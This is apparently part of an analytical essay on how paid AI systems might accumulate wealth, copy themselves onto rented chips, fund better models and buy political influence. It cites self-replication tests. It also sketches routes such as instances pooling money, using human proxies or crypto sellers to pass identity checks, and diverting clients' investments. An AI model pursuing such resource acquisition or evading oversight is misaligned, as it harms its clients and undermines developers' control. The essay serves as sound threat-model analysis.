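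Developers also have a reason to keep balances low. One of Thornley and MacAskill's training methods pays a system for each reward it earns, in amounts chosen so that equal rewards add equal utility. Developers must therefore pay a system with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) more for the same reward as it gets richer. With α = 0.01, a reward that requires a payment of about $1 to a system with no money would require about $79 to one with $400. Once a system has about $460, no payment would add enough utility. Thornley and MacAskill note that the method works only if developers cap both rewards and accumulated wealth.

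### When instances would pool their money

The table treats all the payments as one fund, but they might not be pooled. A billion instances acting separately with $36.50 each can do much less than one buyer with $36.5 billion.

If every instance wants there to be more paperclips, no matter who makes them, each has good reason to give its savings to whichever copy can use them best, which it wouldn't have if it cared only about the paperclips it made itself. Thornley and MacAskill would pay every instance to be safe. But if the instances care equally about each other's money, one salary would be enough, and developers who paid a billion would be paying the group most likely to pool the money.

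Selfish instances might still pool money for the same reason that strangers buy into an investment fund. They would need some assurance of getting it back, which is difficult without enforceable contracts. A human trustee or a program on a cryptocurrency network might provide that assurance. An instance that runs for an hour and then stops for good has little use for savings, so it would spend them at once or leave them to other copies.

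Pooling would matter even more if richer owners got more AI labour per dollar. Maresca allows for this with a parameter λ. At λ = 1, a household that is twice as rich gets twice the AI labour, and at λ = 2 it gets four times as much. With λ = 2, $1 billion in one fund would get a million times as much AI labour as the same sum split evenly among a million owners. Maresca doesn't say what market or political process would allocate AI labour this way, but he thinks λ may well be significantly above 1.

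### Would risk-averse systems stay poor?

Thornley and MacAskill think the AI systems they want to train would pose little danger by saving, because these systems would be extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets. That reluctance would make it "all but impossible" for them to grow their wealth and gradually take over.

We can check this by working out how much a CARA investor would put into shares. Suppose it has wealth w₀ and chooses between a safe asset, paying interest r, and a risky one. The risky asset's return above r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². If the investor puts K dollars into it for a year, its final wealth has mean w₀(1 + r) + Kμ and variance K²σ². For a CARA investor facing a normal distribution, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the mean minus α/2 times the variance:

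w₀(1 + r) + Kμ − (α/2)K²σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives μ − αKσ² = 0, so

K = μ/(ασ²)

The amount the investor puts into shares does not depend on its wealth. With α = 0.01, an expected excess return of 5% and volatility (the standard deviation, σ) of 16%, it puts 0.05/(0.01 × 0.0256), or about $195, into shares whether it has $1,000 or $1 billion. It keeps the rest in the safe asset.

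Its expected gain above the safe rate is Kμ, which equals (μ/σ)²/α, or a little under $10 a year. Even if it were skilled enough to sustain a ratio of return to volatility of 2, which very few human funds have done, it would expect to gain only about $400 a year. To expect an extra $1 billion a year, it would need a ratio of over 3,000. So a single system that really had this utility function could not get rich by taking risks in markets.

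The result is weaker for the less risk-averse system they also consider. At α = 0.000001, the stake is $1.95 million. A system earning $1,000 a day would need more than five years to earn that much, and until then it would want to put all its savings into shares. While its fortune was growing fastest, it would look like an ordinary, rather bold investor. A million such systems, each separate, could eventually hold nearly $2 trillion in shares.

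The number of separate owners matters at α = 0.01 too. A billion copies that count their money as one fund and apply the same α to the total will together hold $195 in shares, but if each cares only about its own wealth, each will hold $195, for a total of $195 billion. They could also share risks by each taking a small part of every investment, which would let them fund ventures far too risky for any of them alone.

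Safe investments also compound. A billion dollars at 4% earns $40 million in the first year, and a cautious system that left it there for decades would become rich in absolute terms. Its share of the world's wealth could still fall, because safe assets usually return less than riskier ones. From 2023 through 2025, US Treasury bills returned about 15% in total, while UBS's figures imply that the world's wealth grew 21%. On those numbers, Thornley and MacAskill's conclusion holds for the share of a system that relies on interest alone.

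Safe interest rates might rise if people came to expect rapid automation. In Maresca's model, they rise above the return on productive capital, because lenders want compensation for giving up a chance to control AI labour. A cautious AI system could lend at 10% or more in the years before AI replaced human workers. But control of AI labour would then go to owners of capital, so a system that had lent its money instead of buying capital would control less of that labour.

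An AI system can refuse every risky investment and still collect wages. In the table's column for no excess growth, payments of $3.65 trillion a year bring holdings to the 10% mark in 17 years. Risk aversion limits the growth of AI-held wealth mainly by allowing developers to keep the payments small, and only secondarily by changing how the systems invest.

### Which investors end up with the money

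Training will probably not give every system the same attitude to risk. If some systems take more risks or spend less than others, AI-held wealth may gradually become concentrated in those systems.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time, Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time, which gives an average growth rate of about 2% per bet. Staking more makes both wins and losses larger, and beyond a certain point the losses outweigh the wins.

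By the same reasoning, an investor should put a fraction μ/σ² of its wealth into shares. With the figures above that fraction is 1.95, so the investor should borrow nearly as much as it owns and put everything into shares. A CARA investor's stake is the same fraction multiplied by 1/α. With α = 0.01, it invests the same amount as a Kelly investor with $100 would, however rich it becomes.

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that when investors with different rules trade with each other and all save at the same rate, wealth eventually shifts to those who follow Kelly's rule with accurate beliefs. If saving rates differ, a high enough rate can make up for a worse investment rule. In a 2006 paper, they let investors choose how much to save. They found that long-run survival depends on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes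 to risk, provided that investors have a full range of financial contracts and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

This kind of selection tends to be slow. With the same share prices as before, a Kelly investor's wealth grows about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than that of an investor who holds only shares and doesn't borrow. With that lead, $1 billion would take around 950 years to become a tenth of the world's wealth. Selection among AI systems could be faster, because the cautious ones would hold so little in shares. If bold systems started with 1% of AI-held wealth and their wealth grew five points a year faster than the rest, they would own half of it after 92 years. With a lead of 20 points, it would take 23 years.

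A risk-neutral system offered the 60% bet repeatedly would stake everything every time instead of following Kelly's rule, because that maximises its expected wealth. It would almost certainly go broke. If a million instances did this independently, starting with $100 each, about 37 would still have money after 20 rounds, with some $105 million each. After 50 rounds there would probably be none. The average result looks good for a while because a few winners have so much money.

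Risk-neutral instances with a shared goal could avoid this by pooling their funds. If they spread the money over a million independent bets, they could grow it by almost exactly 20% a round, with hardly any risk of ruin. Real investments are rarely so independent, as shares tend to fall together. But pooling could let a large group of cooperating instances get the growth that risk-neutral agents want without the usual risk of ruin.

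### Whether people could keep pace

All of these calculations depend on how fast everyone else's wealth grows. People could hire AI systems to invest for them, and might then earn the same returns.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence, without any coordinated attempt to seize power, as machines became more competitive at work, decision-making and even companionship. Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would stop earning wages, but he doesn't see why they would stop owning things. Superhuman AI could invest their capital for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human.

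Davidson also doesn't see why competition would force people to give AI systems property, since an owner could let a system run his investments unsupervised and still keep the profits. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own significant capital. In the share equation, H as a whole might keep pace with A while some people fell far behind.

Restricted access to investments seems more likely to make a few people very rich than to help AI systems outgrow people in general, though a common rejoinder is that some AI systems would have better opportunities than human investors. American securities law has long kept most people from buying shares in private companies, and the leading AI companies did much of their growing while private. A system inside such a company might learn of an opportunity early and act on it quickly with many copies.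 But the same law would keep out most AI systems, which can't own shares in their own names at all, and the people who may buy those shares can have AI advisers too.

The rejoinder is stronger where the AI system gains its advantage at the expense of the person it is supposed to advise. Suppose a system finds an investment that will return 30% but is too small to absorb both its own money and its client's. A loyal adviser would give it to the client, while a disloyal one would take it and find the client a respectable 7% return elsewhere. The client may never learn of the better investment. Davidson's argument excludes this case because it assumes that misaligned AI doesn't sabotage the investing.

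Davidson also describes how owners might lose some of their share of the economy without being deceived. People could come to accept AI systems pursuing their own projects with a growing part of the economy. Those who disapproved might keep their share for a time by investing sensibly, but they would have to use misaligned systems to do it, and their numbers would shrink as attitudes changed. He offers this as the best case he can make for the other side and finds it more convincing than he expected.

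Some people also doubt that ownership would still matter. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast imagined a small group of people who nominally owned a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but contributed nothing to it and made none of its decisions. He compared them to kings who lost absolute power and became figureheads. He thought their property rights might still be respected, perhaps because people would cost so little to support, but he didn't take this for granted.

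If that happened, the share equation would still hold, but counting wealth by legal title rather than control would give the wrong value of s. A pension fund with an AI manager belongs to its members as long as the manager serves them, but it becomes AI-held wealth to the extent that the manager can use it for something else. AI-held wealth could therefore jump without any compounding. If AI systems managed all the world's personal wealth and diverted 0.01% of it each year, they would take $55 billion a year, which is more than a billion instances would earn in a year at 10 cents a day each.

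## Turning money into compute, copies and better models

An AI system that owned a computer could run a copy of itself on it and keep what the copy earned. If the copy earned more than it cost to run, the system could save up for a second computer and, with copies running on both, save for a third twice as fast. People can't invest this way. A plumber with savings can hire a second plumber, but the second plumber will want wages to spend on his own purposes. A copy needs only a machine and electricity, and it may well have the same goals as the original.

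### The earn-and-copy loop

The speed of this loop depends on what a machine earns relative to its price:

growth rate = (net yearly earnings per machine) ÷ (price of a machine)

Net earnings are what the copies on the machine bring in, minus power, cooling and other running costs. Suppose an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large AI models, costs $30,000 and runs all 8,760 hours of the year. If it nets $1 an hour, it earns $8,760 a year, or about 29% of its price. At $5 an hour it earns $43,800, or 146%. A holder that spent all its net earnings on more chips would double its stock in a little under two and a half years at $1 an hour, and in less than six months at $5.

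A leading model usually needs eight or more of these chips to run, but a machine of that size can run many copies at once. Earnings are therefore easier to count per chip than per copy.

The $30,000 is close to the price of a new H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, which cost $31,000 in August 2026 according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Newer chips cost more. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $5.7 million to buy and install a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, or about $79,000 per chip. Running the rack costs between $240,000 and $410,000 a year, or about 40 to 65 cents per chip per hour. The table shows the growth rates at these prices. The figures in brackets allow for depreciation by writing off a fifth of the price each year.

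| Net earnings per chip per hour | H100 at $31,000 | GB300 at $79,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 28% (8%) | 11% (−9%) |
| $2.50 | 71% (51%) | 28% (8%) |
| $5 | 141% (121%) | 55% (35%) |
| $10 | 283% (263%) | 111% (91%) |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because the H100 price leaves out the server and network that the chip needs, and a GB300 does several times as much work in an hour, so it should earn more. But at $1 an hour, even the H100 owner's wealth grows by only 8% a year after depreciation, hardly faster than the world's wealth has grown lately. The loop makes its holder's wealth grow much faster than the world's only at several dollars an hour.

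Renting chips takes much less capital than buying them. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median advertised prices for November 2026 of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips and $1.60 for those released between 2020 and 2023, which include the H100. A month on one of the older chips costs about $1,170. Suppose a system pays for each month in advance, and its work brings in 10% more than the rent. Its money then grows by 10% a month and more than triples in a year. A thin margin is enough for this growth because the system has to put up only a month's rent at a time, instead of the price of the chip.

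At these rental prices, a very risk-averse system paid 10 cents a day could rent one of the older chips for less than four minutes a day. A less risk-averse system paid $1,000 a day could rent 26 of them around the clock, enough for about three machines that could run a large model. Developers could also pay in processor time usable only inside a closed environment, where copies could not sell their work.

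### What stops the loop

Anyone with capital can buy chips. An owner who rented out a GB300 chip at $5.45 an hour for 85% of the year would earn about $36,000 after running costs, or 46% of the chip's price before depreciation. This estimate is probably too high, because Sarı's figure covers several kinds of chip and owners often accept less on long contracts. Whatever the actual return is, human investors can earn it too, so an AI that owns chips would grow richer relative to them only if its copies earn more per chip than the customers who rent from other owners.

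Those tenants can often run the same model. If its work is worth much more than the rent, other firms will run it too, which will raise the rent and lower the price of the work. A system that controlled its own weights would have one advantage over firms that use the model through its developer, because it would pay for the computers but not the developer's profit margin.

The holder's own copies compete with each other as well. Suppose one chip doing a certain kind of work brings in e dollars an hour, and n chips bring in e × n^(−b) each, where b measures how quickly pay falls as the market fills. With rent of c dollars an hour, there is nothing left to gain once

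n = (e/c)^(1/b)

If e is $10 and c is $1.60, the limit is 39 chips when b is 0.5 and about 9,500 when b is 0.2. A holder that owned all the copies would stop sooner, at about 10 chips in the first case and 3,100 in the second, because each new copy lowers what its existing copies earn. It could then try another kind of work, but every other AI system could do the same.

A self-employed AI system might first look for work on freelance platforms, which give some idea of how pay changes. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% worse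 at predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. This would help a newcomer with no history, who would still have to compete on price.

*扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives Upwork figures for the first quarter of 2026. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% from a year earlier and average pay per contract fell 13%, so total pay rose by about 65%. If buyers' demand had not changed, b would be about 0.2. Demand had surely grown, so the true b was probably higher.

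Upwork's managers also told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, Huxiu reports. Clients who used to pay someone to translate a document or design a poster can now do it themselves with a chatbot. An AI freelancer would often compete with the client's own subscription to a similar model. Larger jobs may be less affected. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

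A growing holder may also be unable to find enough chips. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that rental prices in early 2026 were high and almost no chips were available. By Sarı's count, the median rent for the newest chips has risen from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 now, partly because better chips have joined the listings. A system that earned $5 an hour from such a chip would have cleared nearly $3 then, and would lose 45 cents now. Buying chips avoids the rent but requires somewhere to put them. A GB300 rack draws roughly as much power as a hundred American homes and needs liquid cooling.

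Companies that sell computing power usually ask for a payment card and a phone number, and for large orders they want to know who the customer is. A human proxy or a company can handle these checks on an AI system's behalf. Small sellers that take cryptocurrency may ask for less, but they have fewer machines.

A system without access to its own weights can't copy itself, however rich it is. Developers keep the weights of most leading models on their own servers and don't sell them. The system could pay its developer for more instances, as any customer can, but the developer could refuse. At list prices, a wage of 10 cents a day would buy only about a minute and a half of the system's working time.

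An AI system with money could also run a different model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can run those models without permission. But a model that someone else trained would be more like an employee than a copy, and it might refuse instructions or report them. A system whose own weights are public could copy itself instead, limited mainly by money and chips, because its weights are already on computers around the world.

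### What AI systems can earn

The best-known test of whether a model can run a business is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. As of late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, finished with $8,164.

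GPT-6 Astra increased its money 31-fold in a year, but it could not have continued at that rate. The simulated business has one machine at one address, so extra capital eventually stops bringing in more customers. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, or four times the best model's balance. The simulation also gives the model a bank account, a storeroom and a site, which a system starting on its own would have to obtain.

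The standard version has no rival sellers. Andon Labs also runs an "Arena" version in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. The models can trade and cooperate, but price wars break out. These price wars are a very small-scale example of the fall in earnings per copy, though copies that shared a goal would have good reason to avoid undercutting each other.

AI systems have done worse with real shops. Since April 2026 an agent called Luna, which Andon Labs built on Anthropic's Claude, has managed a shop in San Francisco. It orders stock, sets prices and schedules the human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months Luna had just over $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the use of its model. Luna was asking $48 for a book that normally sells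 for $25.

Luna was a kind employer and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, but Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna overlooked labour law. Lukas Petersson, the founder of Andon Labs, said that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests, so a system trading for itself might do somewhat better. The budget was deployment access, since Luna was spending it for Andon Labs. If the money had been Luna's own, Luna would have had less and less to spend on compute, copies and better models.

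A Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona has had similar trouble. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café usually made fewer than 10 sales a day, and that on many days Mona's running costs matched or exceeded the takings. Two small shops can't establish much. Many human shopkeepers lose money in their first year, and both businesses needed premises and staff, which an AI system working online could do without.

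Freelance work is a fairer test of an online worker. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that professionals had completed for clients on Upwork, including ring designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. A typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

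The best system managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index launched. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best score had risen more than sixfold in under a year, and stronger models have come out since. The three tested models also had better conditions than the earlier ones, with a full desktop of professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise drafts.

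At these success rates the models would barely cover their costs. This estimate assumes that a model wins every contract on the list, that clients pay only for acceptable work, and that the projects it can do are worth as much on average as the rest. Fable 5 would then collect 15.8% of $632.60, or about $100 per project. The testers let it spend up to $150. Opus 4.8 would collect about $53 and GPT-5.5 about $40, each on a budget of up to $50. Actual spending was lower, since many projects finished below the limit.

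An AI system would earn far more if it took only the jobs it could do well, but it would have to identify those jobs, and models are bad at judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model and adjusted it to agree with human judges about earlier systems. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3% respectively. An AI freelancer with similar judgement would send clients a lot of bad work and get bad reviews.

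The index leaves out projects that require physical work, direct contact with the client or results over a long period. A self-employed system would also have to find clients and persuade them to pay. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, object more broadly that the tasks in such tests are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean a model could do a whole job. But a system could start the loop without automating whole professions. A few kinds of work that it could do reliably and cheaply might be enough, until the market for them filled up.

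The loop requires more than earning money, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some of the other skills. Its *RepliBench* (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. Models could rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights from weakly protected servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build copies that would last.

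Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds just 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and outside a test the failures might alert someone. The institute also tested the skills separately, mostly in simplified settings, while a real attempt would need all of them in sequence. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and later models are much more capable. At the end of that year, the institute reported that the best models had a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023, though the tests did not include finding customers for the copies.

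### Paying for better models

A system could also spend its money on research. An improvement that halves the computing a job requires lets the same chips do twice as much of it, and a better model may be able to do work that no number of copies of the old one could. If the better model is also better at research, it can speed up the next improvement.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth modelled this feedback with a parameter r. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of computers can do. Doubling cumulative effort means doing as much research again as everyone has ever done.

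Let E be cumulative effort. Software efficiency is then proportional to E^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. More efficient software lets those computers do more research per day, so

dE/dt = k × E^r

where k depends on how many computers there are. The time it takes to double E is proportional to E^(1−r), and each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 23% longer than the last, and progress continues but slows down. If r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time. The later doublings then come so fast that, on paper, infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 times the length of the first. In reality progress would run into some physical limit, but it could go a long way before that. This is a software intelligence explosion, and it needs no new chips.

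Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for AI research. Assadi gives most weight to Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, because its developers' contributions provide a continuous record of research effort. Estimates for AI itself rely on much rougher measures of effort, such as how many people took computer science degrees. In other fields r is usually below 1, as with soybean yields, but estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a 2025 paper for Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a central value of about 1.2. Assadi thinks the chance that r has recently been above 1 in AI is around 50%.

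Assadi puts the chance of an explosion much lower, at 5% to 10%. Past researchers had more computers and more data every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from those. In an explosion, the stock of computers would be fixed and the systems would have to produce their own data. Assadi says they could learn more about chess that way, but not about geography. He has a reason to favour a low number, because his argument for AI property rights works best if progress is gradual. A single system that quickly surpassed everyone would have little need of the law. His point about fixed computers is still a good one, though supporters of a higher number can answer that better software would let researchers run more experiments on the same machines.

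For an AI holder spending its own money, budget size may matter more than r. Suppose a leading developer's computers could double cumulative research effort in one year. A holder with a thousandth as many computers and the same software would need a thousand years for the same doubling. At r = 1.2, the whole series of doublings would take it about 7,700 years. At r = 3.6, near the high end of estimates, it would still take about 1,200. The feedback makes progress accelerate, but a small project starts so slowly that its larger rivals would finish the whole process first.

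This overstates the difficulty in some ways. A holder could read published research and download open-weight models, so it would not have to redo the field's work by itself. It could concentrate on something narrow and neglected, such as making a model better at one kind of freelance job. Developers might also slow their own research for safety reasons while a private project carried on. Even with these advantages, a holder facing a thousandfold gap would have a lot to make up.

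An AI system that paid to develop a better model might not get one that shares its goals. Without access to its own weights, it would have to improve some other model, and even if it could train itself, the training might change its goals. Its developers faced the same problem of controlling a model's goals when they trained it. A misaligned system that understood this might prefer to spend its money on copies.

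### How private budgets compare

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The table compares this total with several sums that AI systems might hold, although much of the spending will serve customers and Amazon's part includes warehouses. The chip counts use the GB300 price of $79,000 and assume that all the money is spent on chips.

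| AI-held money | Amount | Compared with $725 billion | Chips it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system at $1,000 a day, for a year | $365,000 | 0.00005% | 4 |
| A single fund | $1 billion | 0.14% | 12,600 |
| A billion instances at 10 cents a day, for a year | $36.5 billion | 5% | 460,000 |
| A million instances at $1,000 a day, for a year | $365 billion | 50% | 4.6 million |

The 12,600 chips that a billion dollars would buy have several times the processing power of the cluster on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 in 2022. A holder that bought them could train a model as capable as GPT-4. Such a model might be dangerous in some uses, but it would be years behind the leading developers' models.

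The last two rows look more threatening if the instances pooled their wages. But a developer wouldn't pay $365 billion in wages unless the systems brought in considerably more, and it could spend the difference on its own computers. If wages were 10 cents a day, about a thousandth of what developers charge for an instance, developers that put a tenth of their revenue into research would spend about a hundred times their instances' combined wages on it.

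This comparison assumes that the developers' computers serve the developers' goals. If misaligned systems did the research on those computers, they could influence the next model without owning anything, and with a far larger budget. Money and compute of its own would matter most to a system that had already left the developer's computers, or that wanted to hide something from the people running it.

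### Whether an improvement would stay private

A small project could still profit from a discovery its rivals lack. Suppose it owns H100s that net $5 an hour each and finds a way to make them net $10. If it reinvests everything, its annual growth rate before depreciation rises from 141% to 283%. How much it gains depends on how long the method remains exclusive.

Developers seem to catch up with each other within months. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days. If rivals took that long to match an AI holder's discovery, the holder would end that period with about 54% more money than it would have had without the discovery. With a two-year lead, it would have nearly 17 times as much, assuming it could find enough chips and customers.

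Some factors would help an AI system keep a lead for longer than a company can. Companies lose ideas when researchers change jobs, but copies of one AI system would not move to a competitor. The system would also not need to reveal its methods by publishing papers or impressing investors. Outsiders would find a better training method harder to work out than a new product.

But the holder would have to use the discovery to profit from it. If it sold the better model's work, competitors could train their own models on the output, a technique called distillation. They could also infer from unusually good or cheap work that an improvement was possible. The owner of any rented machines could see how much computing the project used, and might be able to copy the weights. The holder could avoid some of this by using the better model only for its own investments, because competitors could learn less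 from its profits about how it made them. Even then, developers with hundreds of times more computing would be looking for the same improvement.

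## Buying influence and hiring people

A few million dollars buys very little of the world's computing power, but it is a lot of money to a candidate for Congress or someone looking for work. People can also do things for an AI system that more chips can't, such as voting for a law or signing a lease. An AI system that is outspent a thousandfold on research by developers might therefore do better to spend its money on people.

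An AI system could use its wealth to gain access to officials, shift public opinion, buy firms or hire people. These differ greatly in price and in how long they take.

| What money buys | Example of the price | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing from officials | About $10,000 for an hour of a US legislator's time, at 1986 prices | Weeks for a meeting, often years for a law |
| Public opinion | About £3 for a quarter of an hour of a listener's time | Minutes, but most of the effect fades within months |
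| Ownership of a firm | $250 million for the *Washington Post* in 2013, $44 billion for Twitter in 2022 | Two to six months |
| Labour | Ordinary wages, plus a premium if the worker must keep a secret | Days |

### Access to officials

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. If contributions bought policy, they would be the best investment in the country, and companies would make far more of them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained thirty years later. Defence contractors and their staff gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government signed about $134 billion of defence contracts. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Yet 40% of the 500 largest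 American companies had no political action committee, a fund through which companies' managers give to candidates.

Their explanation is that contributions rarely change how legislators vote. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three cases out of four, the money had no statistically significant effect, or legislators who received more of it gave the donors less support. The studies that do find an effect are hard to interpret, because donors give to legislators who already agree with them. A legislator who takes money from business and votes for business might have voted that way without the money.

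Ansolabehere and colleagues analysed how often members of the House voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, from 1978 to 1994. On a scale of 0 to 100, an extra $60,000 in corporate contributions was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a rise of more than 30. When they compared the same legislator's votes in years with more and less corporate money, the effect of the money disappeared.

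"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most people give to politicians for much the same reasons that they give to charity. In the 2000 elections, 21 million Americans gave an average of about $115 each and supplied most of the money. Politicians who can raise money this way don't need to sell their votes, which would make it harder for an AI system with wealth to buy a legislature cheaply.

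Money may still buy access to legislators. A 1986 estimate put the price of an hour with a legislator at about $10,000, or around $30,000 in today's money. A system paid $1,000 a day could afford an hour a month, while one paid 10 cents a day would have to save for more than 800 years. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether money affects access in an experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who had all donated to campaigns, but told only a random selection of the offices that the members were donors. The offices that were told made senior people available three to four times as often as the others.

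Interest groups seem to value this access. In 1997 and 1998 they spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what their committees gave to candidates. Estimates of the return vary widely. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that multinational companies had saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for a tax holiday. But the tax holiday also applied to companies that hadn't lobbied, and nobody knows whether it would have passed with half as much lobbying. John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman found in 2006 that universities got between $11 and $36 in earmarked federal grants per dollar of lobbying if a legislator from their area sat on the committee that handed out the money, while other universities gained little from lobbying.

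Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy legislation helps explain how lobbying can bring high returns even though it usually fails. Kang estimated that lobbying barely changed the chance of a policy becoming law, but that the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much. Suppose a proposed law would cost an AI holder $1 billion, and $10 million of lobbying would lower its chance of passing from 50% to 48%. The lobbying would save the holder $20 million on average, twice what it cost, even though the law would still pass 48% of the time.

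An AI system that held wealth would find it easier to block a law than to get one passed. A federal law normally needs the support of the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president, so an opponent has several chances to stop it. A system that wanted Congress to leave AI-held wealth alone would therefore need less influence than one that wanted Congress to grant AI systems property rights. In either case it would need human lobbyists, and US law requires them to register and publicly name the client who pays them.

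### Elections and a distrusted spender

Electing a friendly legislator should work better than winning over a hostile one, since a legislator's party makes such a difference to how they vote. But changing an election result is expensive. According to the research that Ansolabehere and colleagues cite, spending another $100,000 in a typical House race in the 1990s changed the result by no more than a percentage point. The average race cost about $810,000 in total.

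Experiments on advertising also find small or short-lived effects. In 2006 Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues choose at random where and when to run about $2 million of television and radio advertising. The television advertisements moved voters strongly towards Perry, but most of the effect was gone within a week. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck later tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, and found that watching one changed voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on direct contact with voters, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that its average effect on whom people chose in a general election was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party.

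The 2026 midterm elections were the first in which the AI industry spent heavily. Leading the Future, a network funded by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom won, and Public First backed 17, 10 of whom won.

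Those success rates are poor evidence of influence, because a committee can back candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto and AI committees together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side.

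The money may still have helped, since the losing candidates might have done worse without it. Much of the money in the close races also went to Republicans, in a very good year for Democrats. The clearest contest between the two AI networks was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's figures of $8.3 million spent against him and about $15 million spent for him by an Anthropic-backed committee. He lost by 35% to 39% even though more was spent for him than against him, but one race can't show whether either sum mattered.

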